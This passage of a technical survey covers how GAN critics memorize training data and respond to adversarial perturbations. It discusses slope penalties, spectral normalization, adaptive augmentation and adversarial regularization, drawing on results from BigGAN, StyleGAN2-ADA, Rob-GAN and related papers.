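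The update schedule affects how much the critic overfits. As generated images approach real ones, the critic needs more and more steps to distinguish them. Thanh-Tung and colleagues prove, for a linear critic, that a fixed number of critic steps at the generator's learning rate eventually becomes too few, which limits overfitting. The two time-scale rule removes this limit because it lets the critic learn much faster than the generator. In their experiments on a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters, very steep slopes appeared only occasionally under the ordinary schedule but persisted under the two time-scale rule. The rule, which has a convergence proof, therefore made the critic's overfitting worse, at least on this small problem.

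### Penalties on the critic's slope

A slope penalty might prevent memorization by keeping the critic from giving very different scores to nearby images. Whether it does depends on where the penalty applies and which slope it targets.

The zero-centered penalties $R_1$ and $R_2$ apply only at the real and generated samples, respectively. A memorizing critic can output 1 in a small region around each real image and 0 in a small region around each generated image, changing only in between. Its gradient is then zero at every sample, so it incurs no penalty. Thanh-Tung and colleagues conclude that these penalties cannot make a critic generalize, regardless of their effect on convergence.

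The one-centered penalty prevents extreme slopes between real and generated samples, but it still allows a slope of 1 along the whole line from $y$ to $x$, so the two scores can differ by as much as $\|x-y\|$. This distance is large between images. Two colour images of 128 × 128 pixels whose values typically differ by 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, are about 111 apart. The hinge loss requires a difference of only 2 between their scores, so limiting the slope to 1 stops a critic from separating a real image from a generated one only when the two are almost identical. The same arithmetic applies to spectral normalization, which BigGAN's critics had.

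Thanh-Tung and colleagues propose keeping the one-centered penalty's location and changing its target to zero:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla D(\tilde x)\|^2\big],\qquad \tilde x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y,\quad \alpha\sim U[0,1]$$

The difference between two scores is the slope added up along the line that joins them, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big(D(x)-D(y)\big)^2\;\le\;\|x-y\|^2\int_0^1\big\|\nabla D(\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y)\big\|^2\,d\alpha$$

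The penalty averages the integral on the right, so it penalizes the critic for every difference in score between a real and a generated image, including differences it achieves by memorizing. As $\lambda$ grows, the critic generalizes better but separates real from generated images less well, and in the limit it gives every input the same score. The line's end points are the samples themselves, so Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that their penalty has the same convergence guarantee as $R_1$ and $R_2$. They acknowledge that the straight line between two images may pass through inputs that look like neither.

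The paper's clearest test of the critic itself used samples from two Gaussian distributions, for which $D^*$ can be computed exactly. A small network was trained on these samples for 10,000 iterations, without a penalty and with each of three penalties, and its scores were plotted over the plane. The unpenalized critic overfitted, even with a larger sample. The penalty at the samples did not help. The one-centered penalty helped and gave a visibly smoother surface, but the paper's new penalty came closest to $D^*$.

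The one-centered result is evidence that limiting the slope can narrow the generalization gap. Thanh-Tung and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink in high dimensions, for the reason given above. However, they judged these critics by the shape of the plots and did not report a number for the gap.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Thanh-Tung and colleagues gave the critic five updates for each generator update to provoke overfitting. With their new penalty, the generator produced recognizable digits after 1,000 iterations. With the other penalties, or none, it had learned nothing after 10,000. On eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, only the new penalty avoided mode collapse. The generator also produced points on the circle between the clusters, which they count as good generalization, though this is debatable because real data are rare there.

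On ImageNet, the new penalty consistently gave higher Inception Scores than the zero-centered penalty at the samples, and both scored much higher than the one-centered penalty. These scores measure the generator's images, so they are only indirect evidence about the critic.

### A thousand digits and a million photographs

Gulrajani and colleagues tested for memorization directly in the paper that introduced the one-centered penalty. A Wasserstein critic's loss, with its sign reversed, estimates the distance between real and generated images as the difference between their average scores. They computed this estimate once with the real training images and once with held-out real images. If both versions use the same generated images, subtracting one from the other leaves

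$$\mathbb{E}[D(x_{\text{train}})]-\mathbb{E}[D(x_{\text{held-out}})]$$

which is the generalization gap.

Gulrajani and colleagues trained large critics and generators on 1,000 random MNIST digits, with either weight clipping or the gradient penalty as the only regularization. With both methods, the critic's estimate of the distance between real and generated digits differed increasingly between training and held-out data. With the penalty, the estimate on training digits slowly rose while the estimate on held-out digits fell, so the critic was getting better at telling its training digits from generated ones and worse at telling new real digits from them. The researchers conclude that the critic had overfitted faster than the generator and that its loss was no longer a reliable guide to sample quality. Both methods limit the critic's slope, so this is direct evidence that such a limit doesn't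 prevent memorization. However, the test was deliberately severe, with large networks and a sixtieth of the usual training set.

The same thing happened with BigGAN, which was trained on over a million photographs. Its critics classified over 98% of the training photographs correctly, but only 50–55% of held-out ones. A perfect generator would reduce even $D^*$ to chance, but on the training photographs as well as the held-out ones. BigGAN's generator was also far from perfect. Its Inception Score was about 99, against 166 for held-out photographs at the same resolution, so there were real differences for a critic to learn.

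Brock and colleagues tried several ways of constraining the critic, and three of them prevented sudden collapse at some cost in sample quality:

| Constraint on the critic | Collapse | Best Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization only | yes | about 99 |
| with $R_1$ at $\gamma=1$ | no sudden collapse | 20% lower |
| with $R_1$ at $\gamma=10$ | no | 55, or 45% lower |
| with dropout, which randomly switches off 20% of the units in the last feature layer | no | 70 |

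Regularization made the training stable but left the critics no better at recognizing new photographs. Their accuracy on held-out photographs stayed between 50% and 55% whichever form of regularization they used. This result is useful because it separates stability from generalization on a large, realistic dataset.

Brock and colleagues also considered whether memorization causes the collapse. Once the critic scores every training photograph above the hinge loss's margin, only generated images contribute to its updates, and these updates push scores down. If the scores fall far enough, the critic suddenly misclassifies many real photographs and receives a large correction. The largest singular values of the critic's weight matrices showed sudden jumps followed by slow declines, as this explanation predicts.

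Attempts to fix the problem didn't support the account, though. Widening the hinge loss's margin was meant to let more images contribute to each update. With margins up to three times the usual one, the jumps continued and training still collapsed, and wider margins made training unstable. Using a smaller critic or adding dropout, which both reduce the critic's capacity to memorize, made training worse.

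Training on more data helped BigGAN, which ran for hundreds of thousands of iterations on 292 million photographs without collapsing. The largest model trained on these photographs had about 1.2 parameters per photograph, counting both networks, compared with about 120 on ImageNet, so memorizing the whole dataset would have been much harder. This fits the idea that memorization and collapse are related, but Brock and colleagues claim only that larger datasets may ease the instability.

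### Measuring memorization during training

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, examined how memorization develops as the training set shrinks. They trained StyleGAN2, a GAN for high-resolution images, on random subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. Every run included the $R_1$ penalty. To make the runs comparable, they always computed FID against all the available photographs, not just the training subset.

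In every run, FID improved for a while and then began to worsen, and this happened sooner with fewer photographs. The critic's scores for real and generated faces overlapped at first but then drifted apart, and FID began to worsen at about the point where they stopped overlapping. Meanwhile, the critic's scores for held-out faces moved towards its scores for generated ones.

Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two measures of overfitting. In StyleGAN2 a positive score means that the critic considers an image real. Let $\bar D$ be the critic's average score over 256 images of one kind, and let $q_+$ and $q_-$ be the fractions of training images with positive and negative scores. The measures are

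$$r_v=\frac{\bar D_{\text{train}}-\bar D_{\text{held-out}}}{\bar D_{\text{train}}-\bar D_{\text{fake}}},\qquad r_t=q_+-q_-$$

Both are meant to be 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when it is complete.

The measure $r_v$ is the generalization gap as a fraction of the difference between the critic's scores for training and generated images. Suppose that the critic's average score is 2 on training images, −1 on held-out images and −2 on generated images. Then

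$$r_v=\frac{2-(-1)}{2-(-2)}=\frac{3}{4}=0.75$$

Held-out real images score three quarters of the way from the training images to the fakes. Dividing by the difference between the training and fake scores makes $r_v$ independent of the scale of the scores.

Computing $r_v$ requires held-out images, which are scarce when the dataset is small, whereas $r_t$ uses only training images. If the critic gives positive scores to a fraction $q$ of them and negative scores to the rest, $r_t=2q-1$. With 205 positive scores among 256 images, $r_t$ is 0.60. BigGAN's critics gave positive scores to over 98% of their training images, which corresponds to an $r_t$ above 0.96.

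$r_t$ can also be high when the critic has not memorized anything. Suppose the generator is poor and the critic's scores average 2 on both training and held-out images and −2 on generated ones. Then $r_v$ is 0, but $r_t$ is 1 if every training image gets a positive score. $r_t$ is a convenient warning sign when the generator already makes good images, but it should not replace testing the critic on held-out images.

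### Adaptive augmentation

Karras and colleagues used $r_t$ to control a remedy called adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA). ADA randomly transforms every image, real or generated, before the critic scores it. The transformations include flips, shifts, rotations, and changes of scale and colour. A training photograph looks different nearly every time the critic receives it, so the critic can't rely on its exact pixels. The generator's updates pass through the same transformations.

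A single number $p$ sets the probability of each transformation. With the dozen transformations that Karras and colleagues kept, a $p$ of 0.2 leaves fewer than one image in ten unaltered. Training starts at $p=0$. After every 256 images, the program raises $p$ by a small fixed amount if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below. At this rate, $p$ can go from 0 to 1 over about 500,000 images. Adjusting $p$ this way worked better than the best constant $p$, which was too strong early in training and too weak later. If $p$ gets too high, the distortions can start to appear in the generator's images.

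With ADA, training converged for every subset of the faces, and the critic's scores for real and generated images continued to overlap. On small datasets Karras and colleagues measured quality by the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), because FID is biased when there are few real images. Lower is again better. They trained each model from scratch and also starting from a model of FFHQ faces:

| Dataset | Images | From scratch, KID × 1,000, without → with ADA | Pretrained on faces, KID × 1,000, without → with ADA |
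|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces, faces in museum artworks | 1,336 | 35.66 → 2.41 | 3.16 → 0.81 |
| BreCaHAD, breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 89.76 → 2.88 | 18.07 → 3.36 |
| AFHQ, dogs | 4,739 | 9.62 → 1.16 | 4.63 → 1.40 |
| AFHQ, cats | 5,153 | 1.54 → 0.66 | 1.09 → 0.44 |
| AFHQ, wild animals | 4,738 | 0.77 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.15 |

ADA improved every result in the table, but dataset size doesn't explain how much. The dogs and the wild animals have almost the same number of images, yet without ADA the KID for dogs was twelve times as high. Pretraining also helped in every case, and for wild animals it helped more than ADA did. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, ADA and some architecture tuning lowered the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42. Karras and colleagues concluded that this widely used benchmark is itself a limited-data problem.

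Karras and colleagues compared adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) with other ways of regularizing StyleGAN2, including spectral normalization and the one-centered gradient penalty with a Wasserstein loss. They tuned each method extensively, trained it three times, and found ADA significantly better than all the others. Making the critic smaller generally hurt the results and didn't prevent overfitting, as Brock and colleagues had found.

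This comparison is not a clean test of whether a strict limit on the critic's slope reduces memorization. Karras and colleagues got better results by leaving spectral normalization off the critic's first layer, skip connections and last layer. Spectral normalization guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 only when it is applied to every layer, so their critic did not have that guarantee. The one-centered penalty was unstable in their setup, and they had to cut the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.001. The comparison also ranked the methods by the quality of the generated images, which a method could improve without making the critic more accurate on held-out photographs.

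*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a survey by De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), still lists overfitting, mode collapse and failure to converge among the problems of training on small datasets. Many of the methods it reviews adapt a GAN already trained on a large dataset. One of these, FS-GAN, splits each weight matrix into singular vectors and singular values, freezes the vectors and trains only the values. For a 512 × 512 matrix, this leaves 512 adjustable numbers out of 262,144, and so much less capacity to memorize. Another study in the survey compared several adaptation methods, including ADA. Some kept the variety of the original dataset but made worse images of the new one, while others made good images with far less variety.

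### Whether a critic has to generalize

Brock and colleagues don't regard memorization as a fault, because they see the critic's role as "not explicitly to generalize, but to distill the training data" and give the generator a useful signal. The generator never receives a real image and learns only from the gradient of the critic's score at the images it generates, so the critic can memorize individual training images without the generator reproducing them.

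*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* checks whether BigGAN copied its training set by finding the training photographs closest to some of its samples. The closest photographs, measured by pixel values and by the features of two pretrained classifiers, were visibly different. Interpolating between noise vectors also changed the images smoothly, which would be hard to explain if the generator had stored separate photographs. Inspecting selected samples makes wholesale copying unlikely but can't rule out occasional copying.

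On a small dataset, FID can't distinguish a generator that has learned about faces in general from one that has only memorized its training photographs. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that outputs its training photographs unchanged. With 1,000 faces, ADA's generator had the same FID.

How much memorization hurts also depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 faces, strong augmentation gave the best images. With 10,000 it helped less, and with 140,000 every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Karras and colleagues reached 140,000 by adding mirror images to the full set. BigGAN's best images also came from runs whose critics had memorized ImageNet. If the aim is only to train a good generator on plenty of data, the view of Brock and colleagues holds up well.

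Memorization matters more for a critic kept as a judge after training. When Brock and colleagues stopped updating the critic, the generator collapsed immediately. A critic that judges images from other sources has to score photographs it has never seen, and BigGAN's critics would reject nearly half of the genuine ones.

A generator gains nothing when the critic rejects good images, but Karras and colleagues found that overfitting also made the critic too lenient. Without augmentation, the critic's gradients became simpler as training went on, until they depended on only a handful of features. A generator could get those features right and otherwise produce nonsense. With ADA, the gradients stayed detailed and the generator's images did not deteriorate in this way.

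## Small input changes that move the score

An overfitted critic may ignore most of an image, but a critic can also react strongly to changes that don't matter. An adversarial input is one changed to move the critic's score without a matching change in quality, such as a photograph whose pixel values have all shifted by amounts too small to see.

Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, call a critic robust at an input $x$ if no small change $\Delta$ moves its score by much:

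$$|D(x)-D(x+\Delta)|<\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\|_p<\delta$$

The radius $\delta$ limits the size of the change, usually measured as its Euclidean length or as the largest change to any single pixel value.

The simplest way to look for an adversarial input takes one step along the critic's gradient. It raises every pixel value that would increase the score and lowers every value that would decrease it, all by the same amount $\eta$:

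$$\Delta=\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla D(x)),\qquad D(x+\Delta)\approx D(x)+\eta\,\|\nabla D(x)\|_1$$

The score rises by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixel values, so thousands of tiny effects add up. Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes many such steps and moves the image back into the permitted range whenever it leaves.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, attacked an ordinary GAN's critic in this way. Changing each pixel value in real photographs by at most 1/255 misled the critic, although the photographs looked the same to a person. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

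### The generator as an attacker

An attacker needs the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the image, and GAN training uses that same gradient to update the generator. Liu and colleagues write out the connection. Let $g$ be the critic's gradient at a generated image $G(z)$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of that image with respect to the generator's parameters. For a single image, a step with learning rate $h$ that raises the score changes the parameters by $hJ^\top g$, so

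$$G'(z)\approx G(z)+h\,JJ^\top g,\qquad D(G'(z))\approx D(G(z))+h\,\|J^\top g\|^2$$

The score rises unless $J^\top g$ is zero, whether or not the image has improved. With a small learning rate the image barely changes, so if its quality hasn't improved to match the higher score, the result is an adversarial input.

The generator is more restricted than a direct attack in how it can change an image. The matrix $JJ^\top$ limits it to changes that its parameters can produce, and each real update averages over a batch of images. The generator may therefore be unable to produce the fine pixel noise that a direct attack adds.

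At its next update, the critic learns to score the changed images as fake. Ordinary GAN training thus already includes adversarial training on generated images, as Liu and colleagues point out, but not on real ones. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) doubt that this correction is enough. They expect the generator to find a new adversarial pattern whenever the critic learns to recognize the old one.

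Liu and Hsieh also argue that a critic with steep slopes slows training down. To raise an image's score from about 0 to about 1 in one update, the change in the generator's weights $w$ must satisfy

$$1\;\lesssim\;L_D\,L_G\,\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|$$

Here $L_D$ is the critic's Lipschitz constant and $L_G$ limits how fast the images change with the generator's weights. If $L_D$ is large, a tiny change in the weights can fool the critic, and they infer that the generator then learns very slowly. The inequality gives the smallest step that could fool the critic, not the step the generator takes, so the inference needs experimental support. In their experiments, adding adversarial attacks to GAN training made it converge three to seven times faster.

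### What a Lipschitz bound allows

A critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot change its score by more than the Euclidean length of the change to its input. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If they run from −1 to 1 and each changes by 16/255, the length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{16}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0627\approx 3.48$$

On this scale, a change of 16/255 is eight of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary 8-bit image. The bound allows this change to move the critic's score by up to 3.48, which is enough to move a generated image's score across the hinge loss's whole gap of 2.

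Larger images have more values, so a smaller change to each is enough:

| Image size | Values | Change per value at which the bound reaches 2 | The same in 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.036 | 4.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.018 | 2.3 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 0.009 | 1.2 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 0.0045 | 0.6 |

These figures are the most the bound allows, and an input that reaches them may not exist. The score moves by the full 3.48 only if the critic's gradient has length 1 all the way along the change and is spread evenly over all 3,072 values. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over only 100 values, the same change moves the score by about 0.63.

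A critic can also satisfy the hinge loss with a much gentler slope. Two 32 × 32 images that typically differ by 0.5 per value are about 28 apart, so a slope of 0.07 along the line between them is enough to separate their scores by 2. If the slope were no steeper than that anywhere, the change of 16/255 would move the score by at most 0.25. Spectral normalization allows both the gentle critic and the steep one.

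A critic can also have a Lipschitz constant above 1 even if every layer is normalized. The bound for spectral normalization assumes that the layers form a chain, but image critics often have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the block alone has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and five such blocks in a row can have a constant of 32.

Gradient penalties act on the critic's slope only at points sampled during training, so they offer no guarantee for arbitrary inputs. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) describes the penalty as a soft restriction that usually leaves the Lipschitz constant above 1. The one-centered penalty applies on lines between real and generated images. An adversarial input will almost never lie on one of these lines, so the penalty affects the critic's slope at that input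 only indirectly.

Some researchers have used attacks to decide where the penalty should apply. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, penalizes violations of the Lipschitz condition directly, whereas earlier methods penalized the norm of the gradient. The method builds on virtual adversarial training, which finds the small change that most affects a network's output and trains the network to resist it. Earlier attempts to penalize violations directly were mostly impractical, but this one performed competitively in Wasserstein GANs.

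### Generated images with adversarial neighbours

A generator can raise its score without adding noise to an image if one of its other outputs looks almost the same and scores much higher. Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) looked for such pairs in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*. They call a generated image $G(\hat z)$ an adversarial example if the critic scores it as real and it lies within a distance $\delta$ of another generated image $G(z)$ that the critic scores as fake.

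With $\delta=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, they found that the proportion of generated images with such a neighbour was large and unstable for various GAN models. Their experiments include an unstabilized DCGAN, the spectrally normalized SNGAN, and two models that share SNGAN's architecture, SSGAN and InfoMaxGAN. However, they discuss the measurement for the models as a group, so it is weak evidence about spectral normalization in particular.

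The result also depends on which $p$-norm measures the distance, since the definition allows any of them. If 0.1 is a Euclidean distance, a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can give the two images scores at most 0.1 apart. If the images then fell on opposite sides of the boundary between real and fake, that would mean only that both scores were close to it. If 0.1 is instead the largest change to any one value, it is almost 13 steps in an 8-bit image, and the scores could differ by as much as 5.5.

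Li and colleagues' remedy is direct adversarial training. Before each critic update, it shifts every real image towards the score of a typical generated image, and every generated image towards the score of a typical real one. For a real image $x_r$, the shift is

$$\delta(x_r)=-\epsilon\,\nabla_{x_r}\Big|\,g_1(D(x_r))-\overline{g_1(D(x_f))}\,\Big|$$

where $g_1$ is the term for real images in the critic's objective and the bar marks an average over a batch of generated images $x_f$. The critic trains on the shifted images, and the generator trains as usual. To first order, the critic's objective on a real image becomes

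$$g_1(D(x_r))\;\mp\;\epsilon\,(g_1')^2\,\|\nabla D(x_r)\|^2$$

The sign is negative when the critic ranks the real image above the average generated one, so the method acts as a zero-centered gradient penalty. When the critic ranks the image wrongly, the sign is positive and training favors a steeper slope. Li and colleagues intend this to help the critic recover from its mistakes. This also means that when a generated image scores as more real than the average real one, training lowers its score but makes the score steeper around it.

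With direct adversarial training, the proportion of generated images with adversarial neighbours fell and stayed low. Li and colleagues also used projected gradient descent to attack the critics of DCGANs trained on MNIST digits. The attack still succeeded against the critic given direct adversarial training, but it took an average of 37.36 iterations on generated digits, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary critic, and 7.44 on real digits, compared with 3.88. The generated digits came from a generator that had not converged, so they may have been unusually easy for the critic to reject.

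The method also improved SNGAN's images on CIFAR-10, lowering the FID from 19.75 to 17.93. Shifting only the real images gave an FID of 19.48, and shifting only the generated ones gave 19.64. Training failed when the images were also shifted during the generator's updates, with an FID of 292. The method made almost no difference for InfoMaxGAN, with an FID of 17.69 compared with 17.71. The gain for SNGAN suggests that spectral normalization had left its critic with some weakness, but the method also acts as a gradient penalty, which can improve images for other reasons.

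### From a robust critic to a smooth objective

Zhou and Krähenbühl prove that a robust critic gives the generator a smooth objective. As in the Dirac-GAN, their critic gives high scores to fakes. Let $L(G,D)=\mathbb{E}_x[f(-D(x))]+\mathbb{E}_z[f(D(G(z)))]$, and let $\ell(G)=\max_D L(G,D)$ be the generator's loss against the best critic. They assume that $f$ is concave and that critics are robust on average over generated images, so that for every change $u$ with $\|u(z)\|_p<\delta$,

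$$\mathbb{E}_z\big|D(G(z))-D(G(z)+u(z))\big|<\varepsilon$$

The theorem then states that

$$|\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)|<\varepsilon C$$

where $C$ is the expected slope of $f$, which is below 1 for the original GAN loss and exactly 1 for the Wasserstein loss.

The proof is short. Let $D_G$ be the best critic against $G$. Against the changed generator $G+u$, it can do no better than the best critic there, so $\ell(G+u)\ge L(G+u,D_G)$. Subtracting this from $\ell(G)$ cancels the terms for real data and leaves

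$$\ell(G)-\ell(G+u)\le\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(D_G(G(z)))-f(D_G(G(z)+u(z)))\big]$$

The robustness assumption limits the right side, which is the effect of a small input change on the critic's loss. Swapping $G$ and $G+u$ gives the other direction, provided the best critic against $G+u$ is robust too.

To make the critic robust, Zhou and Krähenbühl subtract $\lambda\rho$ from its objective, where

$$\rho(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_z\max_{\|v\|_p<\delta}\big(D(G(z))-D(G(z)+v)\big)^2$$

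They call this adversarial regularization. For any loss $f$ that is never positive, they prove that the best critic's average score change is at most $\sqrt{-2f(0)/\lambda}$. A critic that always outputs 0 has an objective of $2f(0)$ and no penalty, so the best critic's objective must be at least $2f(0)$. Without the penalty, its objective can't exceed 0, so its penalty is at most $-2f(0)$. For the original loss, $f(0)=-\log 2$, and the bound is 1.18 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.12 at $\lambda=100$. The proof doesn't cover the Wasserstein loss, where $f(t)=t$ can be positive.

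Both results concern an average over generated images, so a critic could satisfy the condition even if one image in a hundred had a neighbour with a badly wrong score. A search for blind spots is meant to find such images. In practice, training also replaces the maximum in $\rho$ with a single gradient step, which can miss stronger attacks.

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, so a smooth objective doesn't imply a robust critic. Suppose the real data are the single point 0, the generator always outputs 0.5, and the critic can be any function. With the original loss, the generator's objective is the same for every output other than 0, so it is flat around 0.5. The best critic scores 0 as real and 0.5 as fake, but the loss doesn't constrain its scores anywhere else. It could score 0.51 as real, and changing the generator's output by just 0.01 would then fool it completely.

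### Image quality as evidence of robustness

Zhou and Krähenbühl judged their method by FID and did not report how well the trained critics resisted attack. They compared it with no regularization, random noise added to the images, the one-centered gradient penalty, and a variant called robust feature matching. The variant penalizes changes in the critic's last layer of features rather than in its score, and also penalizes large weights in the final layer.

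| Dataset and loss | None | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularization | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| CIFAR-10, least squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| CelebA, original | 34.63 | 14.23 | 19.61 | 12.04 | 12.15 |
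| CelebA, least squares | 36.27 | 14.06 | 21.56 | 15.60 | 11.45 |
| CelebA, Wasserstein | 53.50 | 19.41 | 16.12 | 14.16 | 13.40 |

Adversarial regularization beat the gradient penalty in five of the six rows. The exception was the Wasserstein loss on CIFAR-10, where the gradient penalty reached 26.20 and adversarial regularization 28.42. Robust feature matching beat the gradient penalty in all six rows. It also gave the best FID in 37 of 55 randomly chosen combinations of loss, architecture and training settings, compared with 11 for the gradient penalty.

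Some of these results are hard to explain if FID tracks robustness. On CelebA with the least squares loss, random noise, which involves no attack, gave better images than adversarial regularization. Training against a stronger attack should make a critic more robust, but it did not reliably improve the images. For example, on CIFAR-10 with the original loss, adversarial regularization with projected gradient descent gave an FID of 26.00, slightly worse than the 24.06 from a single gradient step.

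The ranking also changed when Li and colleagues reran the comparison on CIFAR-10 using Zhou and Krähenbühl's code, with a different learning rate and optimizer setting. The gradient penalty now beat adversarial regularization with all three losses:

| Loss | None | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularization | Direct adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.20 | 27.80 | 29.37 | 26.98 |
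| Least squares | 25.20 | 24.40 | 26.49 | 24.38 |
| Wasserstein | 29.43 | 26.03 | 27.26 | 25.67 |

Li and colleagues' method performed best, though with the least squares loss it beat the gradient penalty by only 0.02. They had no stake in how the two older methods compared, so the reversal between those two is a good reason not to infer much about critics from small differences in FID.

### Attacking the real images

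Liu and colleagues' AS-GAN and Liu and Hsieh's Rob-GAN both attack the real images during training, but they do it differently and test different things.

AS-GAN first updates the critic as usual. It then shifts each real image by one gradient step in the direction that most increases the critic's loss, and updates the critic again on the shifted images, still labeled as real. This adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. On CIFAR-10, shifts of between 0.5/255 and 3/255 per pixel value improved FID, while larger shifts gave worse FID than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues explain that large shifts visibly degrade the photographs, which trains the critic to accept bad images as real.

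Two control experiments give some evidence that the improvement came from fixing a weakness along the critic's gradient. Updating the critic twice on the same unshifted images gave results close to the baseline. Shifting the images by Gaussian noise instead of along the gradient gave results slightly worse than the baseline. Liu and colleagues also plotted the critic's gradients on photographs of faces. The ordinary critic's gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained critic showed the outlines of faces.

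Rob-GAN replaces every real image with one altered by projected gradient descent. Its critic has two outputs, one that separates real from generated images and one that names the object in the image. Liu and Hsieh fine-tuned the second output separately and used it to measure robustness. On 64 × 64 images from 143 ImageNet classes, with an attack that could change each value by up to 0.03, Rob-GAN's classifier was right 13.7% of the time, compared with 8.32% for a classifier trained by standard adversarial training. These results don't show whether the score for real and generated images also became harder to manipulate.

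In another experiment, Liu and Hsieh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial images and tracked the size of its gradient, which settled at a low level on training images but kept growing on test images. If critics behave the same way, adversarial training will protect the score near the training photographs but do much less for new ones, for reasons like those that make critics memorize. Rob-GAN tries to reduce this gap by giving the classifier an unlimited stream of generated images as extra training data.

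### How much protection a limited slope buys

Liu and Hsieh argue that the gradient penalty and spectral normalization make critics more robust, because a smaller Lipschitz constant means a smaller response to any change. The arithmetic supports them for very small changes. If every value of a 32 × 32 image changes by 1/255, the size that misled Liu and colleagues' ordinary critic, the score of a critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can move by at most 0.22. To move a generated image's score from −1 to 0, the midpoint between the hinge loss's two targets, its values must change by about 0.018 each, or 2.3 steps in an 8-bit image.

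This guarantee is useful, but it requires the whole critic to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the image's score to start far from the midpoint, which many images' scores don't. If the critic already misclassifies an unaltered photograph, as BigGAN's critics often did, the guarantee means only that small changes won't correct the error.

Research on classifiers also supports the case for slope limits. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) notes that spectral normalization and similar methods have made ordinarily trained classifiers more robust to attack. It also proves bounds on how much worse a classifier under attack does on new data than on training data. The part of the bound that comes from the attack vanishes if every layer has a small enough spectral norm. A critic has less room to shrink its norms, because its scores must still separate real images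 from generated ones that look more and more like them.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) found that a GAN's critic can detect adversarial inputs. The critic gave lower scores to images altered to fool a separate classifier, and tended to give the lowest scores to the attacks that damaged the classifier most, although it had never trained on such images. But these attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not to keep the critic's score high. An attacker targeting the critic would do that by following the critic's own gradient.

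The best test would be to attack a spectrally normalized critic directly and report how far its score moves for a given size of change. The published attack results above don't include that test. Li and colleagues counted attack iterations on DCGANs, Liu and colleagues used critics with batch normalization, which doesn't limit the slope, and Rob-GAN's attack results are for a classifier.

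## Defects the critic does not see

A critic can react strongly to tiny changes and still not react to large ones. The generator learns only from changes in the critic's score, so training does not remove a flaw that leaves the score unchanged, even if the flaw is obvious to a person or another program.

Suppose the critic computes its score in two steps, $D(x)=h(T(x))$, and the first step $T$ discards part of the image. Any two images with the same $T(x)$ then get the same score, whatever function $h$ the critic learns. $T$ can discard information because the critic can represent only very simple functions, because a term in its loss penalizes differences between scores, or because its layers shrink the image.

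### What weight clipping does to the critic

Gulrajani and colleagues tested what clipped Wasserstein critics learn by training them to optimality on toy data while holding the generator fixed. The generator's output was the real data plus Gaussian noise $n$ of variance 1. The noise averages zero, so the real and generated distributions have the same mean and differ only in their spread and shape, which are properties of their higher moments. A linear critic cannot distinguish them, because

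$$\mathbb{E}[w\cdot(x+n)] = w\cdot\mathbb{E}[x]$$

A critic must be nonlinear to separate the two distributions. In two dimensions, for example, the noise raises the average of $\|x\|^2$ by 2, so a critic that penalizes distance from the centre would detect the noise.

The clipped critics did not capture the higher moments and learned very simple approximations of the optimal function. Critics with a gradient penalty did not have this problem. Gulrajani and colleagues explain that training drives a clipped critic towards the steepest slope its weights allow, which only extremely simple functions reach. Clipping also pushed the weights towards the two ends of the permitted interval.

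Petzka and colleagues proved how few functions reach that slope. Their result covers networks with ReLU activations whose weights all lie between $-c$ and $c$. Such a network reaches the steepest possible slope only if every unit in the first layer multiplies a given input value by the same number, either $c$ or $-c$, and every later weight equals $c$. It follows that the network can only compute

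$$D(x)=g\Big(\sum_j s_j x_j\Big),\qquad s_j\in\{-1,1\}$$

where $g$ never decreases. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this critic reduces 3,072 values to one signed sum, and any change that preserves the sum preserves the score.

The optimal Wasserstein critic has to reach the slope limit somewhere, so a clipped network can almost never represent it. This doesn't rule out a scaled-down copy of the optimal critic, which would rank all inputs the same way. But the loss improves as the difference between real and generated scores grows, so training can favour a steep, crude function over a more accurate one with gentler slopes.

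Gulrajani and colleagues saw similar problems with limits on the norm of the weights, weight normalization and weight decay. They did not test spectral normalization, which came a year later. They do not claim that the problems always occur in practice, and they found that batch normalization reduces them to some extent.

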